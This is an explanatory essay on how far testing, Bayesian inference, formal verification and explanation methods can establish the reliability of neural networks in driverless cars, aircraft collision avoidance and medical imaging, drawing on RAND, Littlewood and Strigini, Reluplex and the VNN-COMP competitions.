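Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, applied these methods to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

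A car that is twice as safe as human drivers would usually also fail this test. It would cause 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles, and its chance of causing none is only 22%. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

It takes much longer to show that a car is better than human drivers. If a car is really 20% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is safer at all. The hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive that far. If the car is only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Testers estimate a failure rate more precisely as they count more failures, so a safer car has to drive further before they know its rate equally well. The human rate also fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013,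 so a car that passes today might not pass in ten years.

Injuries are common enough to make testing practical. Police reports record about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a system matches human drivers, and 161 million miles would probably reveal a 20% improvement. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths. A car might avoid most minor collisions in city traffic and still fail in some rare situation at high speed.

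The gap is far wider in aviation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers the target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This target is reasonable because it still leaves about a one in ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But nobody can test for it directly, because even 1,000 copies of the system running day and night would need about 340 years without a failure.

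### Why testing alone runs out

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what an observer with no previous opinion should conclude from a period without failures. After *t*₀ hours, the probability that the system will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of running for a million. Observers who can test it for only 1,000 hours can give it even odds of lasting a million only if they were nearly that confident before the test began.

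In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA asked whether engineers could get round this. They looked first at the usual cycle of testing and repair, using data from an experiment in which programmers removed one bug after another. After the first repair, the program failed on 98% of inputs, and after the sixth on fewer than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and just finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

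Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining bugs rarely cause trouble. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity, so gaining confidence in the repaired system from its behaviour requires running it for a long time again.

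Another approach is to have several teams write separate versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. Engineers could then measure each version's failure rate in a feasible test and calculate the failure rate of the combined system. But they would also have to show that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible test can do this at such low rates. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often, a test lasting a hundred years would probably not include a joint failure.

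Experiments can test the assumption of independence at higher failure rates, and the results have gone against it. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. Networks trained on the same scans will probably also fail on some of the same cases.

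Aviation certifies software on the basis of good development practice instead of requiring a numerical measure of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an avionics software standard offers no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data, because their results do not deserve enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice doesn't show that a system meets its reliability target. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A test of about 30,000 demands could support that figure, and separate safety equipment had to provide the rest of the required reliability.

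Some engineers have since treated one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 as the lowest failure rate that anyone can ever demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini reject this view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The limit for a particular system depends on how complex it is, what evidence engineers can collect and how much testing they can do. For example, the limit for a national air traffic control system is very different from the limit for a few lines of code that shut down a reactor.

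### Three assumptions that break in practice

The zero-failure rule assumes that every use is an independent trial. Suppose a hospital tests a network on 3,000 scans, 1,000 from each of three makes of scanner, and the network makes no mistakes. If the scans were independent trials, the rule would exclude an error rate above 1 in 1,000. But if the network works perfectly on nine makes in ten and fails completely on the tenth, the test has a 73% chance of missing the problem. For this type of failure, the hospital has run only three trials. Three successes leave an upper limit of 63% on the share of makes that the network can't handle, and testing millions more scans from the same machines wouldn't lower that limit.

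The test also has to match the system's operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in real use. If *w*(*s*) is the share of inputs of type *s* and *e*(*s*) is the error rate on them, the overall failure probability is

Σ *w*(*s*) × *e*(*s*).

A system's failure probability depends on the share of each kind of input it meets, as KataGo's losses to the ring attack showed. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats reliability as depending on the people who use a system as well as on the system. Thomas (2016) made a similar point in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, when engineers discussed the RAND figures on a mailing list. One engineer had suggested that a hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough to compare crash rates, and Thomas replied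 that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A company that tests mainly on dry, well-marked roads is therefore measuring the failure rate mainly for those roads.

Finally, the system has to stay the same during testing. Driverless cars get new software often, and Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with an update. If updates came every week and none of the earlier miles counted, a fleet of a hundred cars would drive 420,000 miles on each version, less than 0.2% of the 275 million.

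Discarding all the miles driven before an update is probably too strict, because most updates leave most of the system's driving unchanged. But retraining a neural network can change every weight in it, so developers can't just retest the part they changed. They have to argue that the old evidence still applies, and the zero-failure rule doesn't account for how strong that argument is.

### Cheaper tests and what they cost

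A simulator can run many copies of a system at once, faster than real time. This helps most with systems that rarely receive inputs. In Butler and Finelli's example, a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing. If a system receives one input a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the time falls to about 1.3 years. A network that reads scans is closer to the second system, so computing time seldom limits a medical test. It is harder to find out which answers are right, which may take a tissue sample or two years of follow-up.

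For driving, the simulator can be wrong. Suppose a type of crash missing from the simulator would kill one person per 200 million miles in real traffic. Ten billion simulated miles without a death would reduce the uncertainty about every other type of crash, but this type would still kill people at nearly half the human death rate. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash assumed perfect sensors, so they couldn't show what its braking system would have done if a sensor had missed Herzberg. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, but they thought the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the method of judging whether an answer is correct.

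Testers can also collect rare cases on purpose. If a type of tumour appears in one scan in 1,000, a random sample would need about three million scans to include 3,000 of these tumours. A group of hospitals could instead pull 3,000 such scans from its archives. If the neural network misses none, its error rate on this tumour is probably below 1 in 1,000, which means the tumour accounts for at most one error per million scans. Testing each type separately also lets a second hospital redo the sum above with its own share of each type.

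Testers using this method have to know what share of cases each type makes up, and they can only collect types that somebody has thought of. Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and a test built from their own list of situations would probably have left out Herzberg's case as well. Dong and colleagues also distinguish tests that search for as many errors as possible from tests that estimate how often errors will happen. A search for errors is useful for repairs, but the number found is not a failure rate, because testers were deliberately looking for errors. Some newer methods do both to some degree, by picking inputs that the network is likely to get wrong and then weighting the results to correct for that selection.

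### Combining a test with prior confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how its developers trained it and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could honestly supply one, and one chosen for convenience can make the result too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as how confident the assessors are that the failure rate is below a certain value. It then uses whichever distribution consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes using this method for neural networks.

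Suppose that a network for reading scans must make a dangerous error in at most 1 in 1,000 uses. Before the test, the assessors are 80% confident that its rate is no more than 1 in 10,000, and they have no view on where the rate lies if they are wrong. In the worst case, all of the 80% sits at exactly 1 in 10,000, because a lower rate would make a clean run more likely. The other 20% sits just above 1 in 1,000, where a network that breaks the requirement has its best chance of passing the test anyway. After *n* uses without a dangerous error, the confidence that the network meets the requirement is at least

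0.8 × 0.9999^*n* / (0.8 × 0.9999^*n* + 0.2 × 0.999^*n*).

The Bayesian probability that the network is acceptable is 80% before the test, 91% after 1,000 uses and 95% after 1,731. The zero-failure rule requires 2,995 uses, so the prior confidence shortens the test by about two fifths. The two results mean slightly different things, though, because the rule limits how often an unacceptable network would pass, while the Bayesian probability is about this particular network and depends on what the assessors believed beforehand.

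The saving depends heavily on the assessors' initial confidence of 80%. Assessors who start at 90% need only 830 uses, but those who start at 50% need 3,270, which is more than the simple rule requires. If the assessors claimed 80% when the evidence supported only 50%, their confidence after 1,731 uses should be 83%, not 95%.

The 80% is also hard to justify. If an observer knows only that a development method has succeeded in all of its previous *k* projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed again at (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), so three successes give 80%. Here, a success means a network with at most one dangerous error in 10,000 uses, and showing that each earlier network was this reliable would have taken about 30,000 uses without an error. The new project also has to resemble the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

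Conservative inference keeps the assumptions of the simple rule. Zhao and colleagues assume that uses are independent and that the network and operational profile are fixed. They report a common belief that dependence between successive uses matters little when failures are rare, but say that this needs more study. The three makes of scanner are a reason for caution.

The method still requires an impractical amount of testing for deaths on the road. With 80% prior confidence that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, a fleet would need to drive about 159 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million.

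### What counts as enough

All of these calculations assume an acceptable failure rate, which statistics can't determine. Dong and colleagues suggest requiring a system to be at least as safe as the human or machine it replaces, while Zhao and colleagues mention a target of 100 times safer than the average driver. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that a system meets that target would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

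The best-known argument for a low threshold is RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, which Kalra and her colleague David Groves published in 2017. They used a model of American traffic to compare two policies. One lets people buy driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting did not save lives under any of the conditions they tried, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short run, the early policy saved more lives under nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

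A fixed 10% improvement can't produce savings of that size. Even if driverless cars replaced every driver in the country overnight, 10% fewer deaths would save about 3,300 lives a year, or 98,000 over 30 years. The larger figures must come mainly from cars that keep getting safer after their release. So the argument depends on whether an early release speeds up that improvement, or at least doesn't slow it down. An early release could well slow it down if a car killed somebody in a way that no human driver would and the public turned against the technology. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one woman was injured.

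The low threshold is also harder to verify. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, testers would need to drive a car that is 10% safer than human drivers about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that it is safer. For a car that is 75% safer, about 580 million miles would give them nearly the same chance. A regulator who adopts the 10% rule will therefore have to release cars without direct proof that they meet it, and some may turn out to be worse than the drivers they replace.

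Correlated errors are another reason to want a margin. Suppose driverless cars carried all American traffic and had 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, but once in ten years a faulty update doubled their death rate for a year. The extra deaths that year would offset 90% of the lives saved over the decade. If the cars had 75% fewer deaths, the same fault would offset only about 3%. Regulators would presumably act long before the year was over, but testing the version before the update wouldn't reveal the fault.

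Self-driving cars that are safer than the average driver can reduce total deaths and still raise the risk for careful drivers and the people around them. Alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, according to Kalra and Paddock. If drunk drivers cover 1% of the miles and cause all of those deaths, the rate for everyone else is about 40% below the average. A sober driver who switched to a car 10% safer than the average would then be about 50% more likely to cause a death. The real difference is smaller, because alcohol doesn't cause every crash it plays a part in. Koopman adds that the human rate is hard to determine because it varies with so many factors, and that companies have an incentive to choose the figures that favor them.

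Early release also raises the issue of consent. A drunk driver who kills somebody has broken the law, whereas a regulator who approves a car knows in advance that it will kill some people who haven't agreed to the risk. Supporters of early release can answer that nobody agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, and that the people who would die during a delay have just as strong a claim to protection. This answer is good if the benefit is real and large, but weaker for a 10% improvement that nobody can verify. Littlewood and Strigini thought that releasing a system before anyone can show that it meets a strict target is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and that engineers shouldn't stretch their evidence to make the decision look technical.

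A limited release makes the choice less stark. Zhao and colleagues describe releasing a system under restrictions and relaxing them as evidence of its reliability builds up. Waymo collected its miles in roughly this way, operating in a few cities at a time. This exposes fewer people to risk while there is little evidence, but the people in those cities bear that risk for everyone who benefits later.

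The right threshold also depends on what people would have without the system. In a Swedish screening programme where two radiologists already read every mammogram, patients would lose relatively little by waiting another two years for better evidence on a network. In Thailand, where retinal specialists are scarce, some patients would get no eye examination without a network. One that misses one case in ten could still be a large improvement for them.

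## What can proof and explanation establish about a neural network?

Mathematical proof can establish that a neural network never gives a particular wrong answer for any input in a precisely described range, including inputs nobody has tested. Researchers have proved such properties for small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. For a network that recognises pedestrians or tumours, nobody can describe precisely enough which images show one, so the proofs cover small changes to pictures whose content somebody already knows. Some researchers hope that explanations of a network's answers can help where proofs can't, but a convincing explanation can still misdescribe what the network does.

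### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Testing can only sample that set, which is why supporting the aviation target takes three billion operating hours. A proof requires no operating hours, but someone must be able to state the property and finish the calculation.

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input *x*, within distance *r*, if

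class(*x*′) = class(*x*) for every *x*′ in which no number differs from the same number in *x* by more than *r*.

If *x* is a picture, the numbers are the brightness values of its pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and *r* is 2. Each value can then go up or down by as much as two levels, independently of the others. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the definition covers about 10^2147 pictures. They all look the same to a person, but there are too many to test one by one.

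The definition doesn't mention the right answer. A network that calls every scan healthy is locally robust everywhere.

A very small network shows how a proof works and why it can become expensive. Many networks use a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 and the output

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

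Suppose somebody claims that *y* is always below 1.5. The quickest way to check is to work out the range of each part and add the ranges. ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because adding the ranges allows both parts to be 1 at once, which can't happen when they depend on the same *x*.

Interval bounds can prove the claim only after the range is split at *x* = 0. If *x* is positive, the second part is zero and *y* = *x*. If *x* is negative, the first part is zero and *y* = −*x*. In both cases *y* lies between 0 and 1, so the claim is true.

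Each split of a ReLU gives two cases, so a network with *n* ReLUs can need up to 2^*n* cases, or about 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. Verification programs therefore try to avoid splitting. The best current ones replace each ReLU with a straight line that lies above it. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is never more than (*x* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*x*) is never more than (1 − *x*)/2. When the two lines are added, the *x* cancels out and leaves 1, which proves without any split that ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) is never more than 1. In a deep network the lines fit less well with every layer, and the program eventually has to split. This is why a proof can take a second for one input and days for another.

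### The aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to verify neural networks of practical interest. The networks were built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. They feared the table was too large for certified aircraft computers, so they tried replacing it with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

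Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but there are always untested encounters between any two tested ones.

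The Reluplex program looks for an input that breaks the property. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds. It treats the network as a set of equations and inequalities, ignores the ReLU rule at first, and then repairs the places where the rule fails. It splits a ReLU into two cases only if several repairs haven't fixed it. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split only about 10% of the ReLUs.

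They checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one. On all 42 networks they tried, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They proved another property, about a distant and much slower aircraft, for 41 networks but ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours, an average of 2.7 hours each.

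One search found a real error. If the aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. The network's output for that input also differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

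The usefulness of a proof or counterexample depends on the property being tested. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers decided that the property was at fault. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep doing so for a while, which the researchers considered acceptable.

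Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five points in one network. At one point, proving robustness within a distance of 0.01 took six seconds, and within 0.1 it took four hours. At another, the network was robust within 0.025 but not within 0.05, so a proof of robustness at one input doesn't establish the same robustness at another.

### What verification programs can do now

Verification has become much faster since then. Developers compare their programs in a yearly competition, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Eleven teams submitted programs, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit,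 and a program can prove the property, give an input that breaks it, or stop without an answer.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It uses straight-line bounds first and splits where they are too loose. These are some of its results:

| Network's task | Change to the input | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
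|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Classifying photographs, 138 million weights | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Classifying small photographs, 100 categories | All pixels | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Classifying small photographs with a transformer | One brightness level in 255 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Recognising indoor objects | Tiny camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 |
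| Recognising traffic signs | All pixels | 45 | 0 | 36 |

Three programs settled every ACAS Xu problem in less than two minutes per problem, including the one property for which Reluplex had found no answer. Modern hardware accounts for part of the improvement, but better bounds and splitting probably account for more.

The photograph network in the second row has about 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) wrote in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that robustness proofs were limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of inputs that could change. The new results relax that limit. But the competition included only 18 problems for the photograph network, the largest competition network whose size Ladner and colleagues list. Language models such as the one behind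 Penda's AI Consult are far larger.

The changes to the input are also very small. For the indoor objects, the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which is less than a robot's camera shakes whenever its motors run.

The two transformers in the fourth row have fewer than 80,000 weights each. Their developers shrank them to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. One of the traffic-sign networks recognises over 96% of German signs, yet no program proved any robustness property for any of the three sign networks. In four cases out of five, the winning program found a picture that changed the answer.

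These figures are mainly useful for comparing verifiers. They don't show what share of real inputs a verifier could handle, because developers often remove the easy problems, and for the transformers they also removed those with known counterexamples.

Researchers can also train a network so that proofs about it become easier, but this makes the network less accurate. One of the competition's networks, which classifies small photographs into ten categories, gets 83.5% of the test pictures right. For 66.0%, a verifier could also prove that no change of up to two brightness levels alters the answer. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to eight levels, gets 57.2% right, and a verifier could also prove that such changes don't alter the answer for 35.5%. Few hospitals would give up that much accuracy for protection against changes that rarely occur by chance.

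### Can the proof itself be wrong?

Verification programs can have bugs. Judges can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can't check a bare claim that none exists. The competition therefore includes problems whose answers the organisers know in advance, and it deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. The judges penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner.

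Another program, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer problems, while the winner proved 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or it may have a bug, since judges penalised ten of its answers on other problems. The judges had no good way to tell, because the developers had removed the transformer problems with known counterexamples.

Most proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, and different machines may round differently. If two classes have almost equal scores, the installed network could give a different answer from the one in the proof. The organisers now run every counterexample on a fixed software version, which makes their decisions repeatable, but a hospital's own computer may still give different results.

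A language model wrote most of Vibecheck, the program in second place, over two months under its developers' direction. The judges found no wrong answers from it, but a regulator would have good reason to ask for more than a clean record. In the long term, the organisers want every program to write out its proof in a form that a separate and much simpler program can check, so that users would have to trust only the checker.

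### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee without analysing the network's internals, so it also works for large networks. The computer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The final answer is the class that comes up most often.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. The final answer can't change if the picture changes by less than

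*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable has a 90% chance of falling below Φ⁻¹(0.9), which is about 1.28. If σ is 0.5, *p*A is 0.9 and *p*B is 0.1, then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The formula works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a change of size *d* lowers *p*A from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − *d*/σ) and raises *p*B from Φ(−1.28) to Φ(−1.28 + *d*/σ). At *d* = 0.64 both reach 50%. For any smaller change, the original class still has the higher probability, however erratically the network's output varies from picture to picture.

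Here the size of a change means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows one value to change by almost two thirds of the full range. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a change spread evenly over all of them could alter each by only about 0.0017, less than half a step on a 255-step brightness scale.

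The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a large network, so the computer has to estimate it from a sample. If the network assigns 1,000 noisy copies to the same class, *p*A is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, by the same reasoning as the zero-failure rule. With σ at 0.5 and *p*B at no more than the remaining 0.7%, *R* is about 1.23. If 10,000 copies all got the same class, *R* would rise to 1.60, so ten times the computing extends the radius by less than a third.

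The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sample was misleadingly good. A hospital that issued such certificates for 10,000 scans could expect up to ten of them to rest on an estimate that was too high. This risk is small compared with the others in a clinic. A more serious problem is that the network has to classify noisy scans. More noise gives a larger radius but can also hide a small tumour, and then the certificate guarantees only that the wrong answer will stay the same for any change to the scan within that radius.

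### What nobody can write down

Smoothing and exact proof both protect an answer against small changes to the input, but neither shows that the answer was right. To prove that, someone would have to write a specification of the task, stating what the network must do.

This was possible for parts of ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities. "The other aircraft is near and approaching from the left" can be written as a few inequalities about distance, angle and speed, and "advise a strong right turn" means that the score for that turn is the lowest of five. The proofs cover only the advice. Whether the aircraft then avoids a collision also depends on its sensors and on how it turns, and Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

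"This picture shows a pedestrian" doesn't translate into inequalities about 150,000 brightness values. Bensalem and colleagues note that engineers use neural networks for tasks like recognizing pedestrians because they can't program a solution directly.

Bensalem and colleagues define a network's overall error the way testers do, as the probability that it fails on an input it receives in use. Proving that this probability is small would require a formula for the correct answer to every input, but researchers have only examples, which are pictures that people have labelled. Sometimes there isn't even a single correct answer. When two physicians rated the same visit in Kenya, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

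Robustness proofs avoid this problem by starting with a labelled picture and assuming that the label stays right for almost identical pictures. This is reasonable, but those pictures cover very little of what happens on a road. If a camera's picture shifts sideways by a single pixel, every point on a sharp edge can change from black to white, which is far outside a limit of two brightness levels. A picture of Elaine Herzberg pushing her bicycle across the road in Tempe would have differed even more from any photograph of a person on a crosswalk, so a proof around every picture in the training set would not have covered it. Similar proofs around ordinary Go positions would not have found KataGo's weakness either, because large rings don't occur near those positions.

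Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people want from a system and what its specification requires. They attribute the gap partly to open environments such as public roads, where conditions change over time and some arise that nobody listed. Better verification programs can't close this gap, because they start from the specification.

Researchers have tried to describe more natural changes. For one set of problems in the 2026 competition, they trained a generator to draw camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and joined it to a network that estimates the distance. The combined network has only five inputs, so a verifier can check whether the estimate is close to the chosen distance for every image the generator draws within a range of those inputs. The winner proved this in eight of 21 problems and refuted it in 12. This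 test is much closer to the real task than changing an image's brightness, but the proof covers only images that the generator can draw. It would not cover a trailer in fog, for example, if the generator never learned to draw one.

Another set of problems concerns sentences, some of them questions to a medical chatbot. The researchers rewrote each sentence in many ways, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the lists. The winner proved that the network assigns the same class to every point in the box in 418 of 1,080 cases and found a counterexample in the other 662. But a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence, so some of the counterexamples may be impossible inputs. A patient may also phrase the question in a way that lies outside the box.

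Proving that a network meets even a partial specification can be useful. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, along with properties to check, such as whether the estimate moves in the right direction when sensor readings change. The competition's winner settled all 62 problems and found 17 violations. A hospital could ask for a similar proof about a network that predicts kidney injury from blood tests, for example that its risk estimate never falls when the only change is a worse result for kidney function. The proof would rule out that error for every patient, but the network could still miss half the injuries.

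Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't deliver provable guarantees for a whole system, and they propose statistical guarantees instead. Statistical guarantees seem right for perception, but they share the limits of testing, including its dependence on how often each kind of input occurs.

### Do users have to understand a network?

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors shouldn't insist on knowing why a network gave a particular answer. They might want an explanation when nobody can prove that the network recognises tumours correctly, but London thinks they should judge it by how accurately it performs a specific task in careful tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and plausible theories about how a treatment should work have often misled them.

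The Swedish breast-screening trial fits this view well. Its researchers counted the cancers that radiologists found with and without the network, and the count would be just as valid if no radiologist understood the network. But a validation establishes accuracy only under the conditions tested. The pneumonia networks that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from did well on held-back X-rays from the same hospitals. Someone who knew what those networks were using could have predicted that they would do worse elsewhere, before seeing another hospital's results.

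In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that developers should use models that people can follow from the start. An example is a score that adds two points for an abnormal blood test and one point for age. A doctor who knows that the blood sample was spoiled can see which two points came from it and subtract them.

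Rudin objects to using a second method to explain a finished network. If such an explanation matched the network in every case, it could replace the network. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the network in the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which cases those are. She also disputes the common belief that an interpretable model must be less accurate, at least for data in which each number has a clear meaning, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. Her view is harder to defend for scans, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

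Her disagreement with London is therefore partly about facts, and a trial could settle that part for a given task. Suppose that out of 100 cancers a network misses 10 and an interpretable model misses 12. Doctors might catch four of the interpretable model's misses, because they can see where its reasoning went wrong, but only one of the network's. Patients would then be better off with the less accurate model, because eight cancers would be missed instead of nine. If doctors caught only one of each model's misses, the network would be better, with nine missed instead of 11. Testing the two models without doctors would not show which case is true.

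For scans, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the network's answer. One way to make a heat map is to hide each patch of the picture in turn and record how much the output changes. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that such methods can't justify trust in the answer for an individual patient. A coloured patch over the lung contains both useful and irrelevant details, and the map doesn't show which of them the network used. The doctor has to guess, and will probably assume the network used the same details a doctor would. The paper recommends thorough validation instead, though it says explanations can help developers look for faults.

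Researchers can test a heat map by asking radiologists to outline the disease and measuring how well the coloured area matches the outline. A common measure divides the area the two share by the total area they cover together. If the outline contains 400 pixels, the coloured area 1,000, and they share 300, the score is 300/1,100, or 27%. A doctor who glanced at this map might still be impressed, because it covers three quarters of the disease.

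A map may get a low score because it misrepresents the network, or because it correctly shows that the network relies on something other than the disease. A high score isn't conclusive either. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain into the chest, and a network could learn to look for the drain. Its heat map would highlight an area close to the right place, but the network would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

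A language model can produce a written reason for its advice, which is easier to read than a heat map. But that reason is also part of the network's output, and it may not describe the calculation that produced the advice. AI Consult included a reason with each alert, yet clinicians ignored much of its sound advice. The trial had no group that received alerts without reasons, so it doesn't show whether the reasons helped.

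Explanations are more useful to developers, who can test them with an experiment. If a heat map highlights a mark in the corner of an X-ray, for instance, the developer can cover the mark on a few thousand X-rays and run the network again. If many of the diagnoses change, the network was using the mark. Bensalem and colleagues describe a process in which developers search for wrong answers and for explanations that conflict with human judgement, and test the network further wherever they find either. The developers attempt formal verification only when neither search finds anything new.

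## Can monitors, backups and human supervisors make up for an unreliable network?

A simple backup can make up for an unreliable network if it can detect danger without relying on the network and has a safe action to take in time. For example, an ordinary navigation system can detect that a drone is straying towards the edge of its permitted airspace and turn it back. A missed tumour is harder to guard against, because anything able to detect the miss would have to read the scan about as well as the network should have. Hospitals mostly rely on doctors for that check, but in experiments doctors often accept wrong suggestions.

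### Trusting the network or guarding it

Engineers can try to make the network trustworthy through better training, testing and analysis, or they can assume that it will fail and guard it with parts that are easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue mainly for guarding. Engineers normally gain confidence in critical software by understanding in detail how it works, and nobody understands a trained network that well. Testing alone can't replace that understanding when failures have to be extremely rare. Bloomfield and Rushby still expect many systems to need some of both.

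A further reason, from *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), is that rules strict enough to make a network safe by itself will probably also limit what it can do, which defeats much of the purpose of using one. The paper suggests working out which functions have to be safe. In its example, a car uses AI for smooth cruise control, and a separate system uses radar or lidar and simple rules to prevent collisions. If the AI drives badly, the separate system brakes more often, which is annoying but not dangerous.

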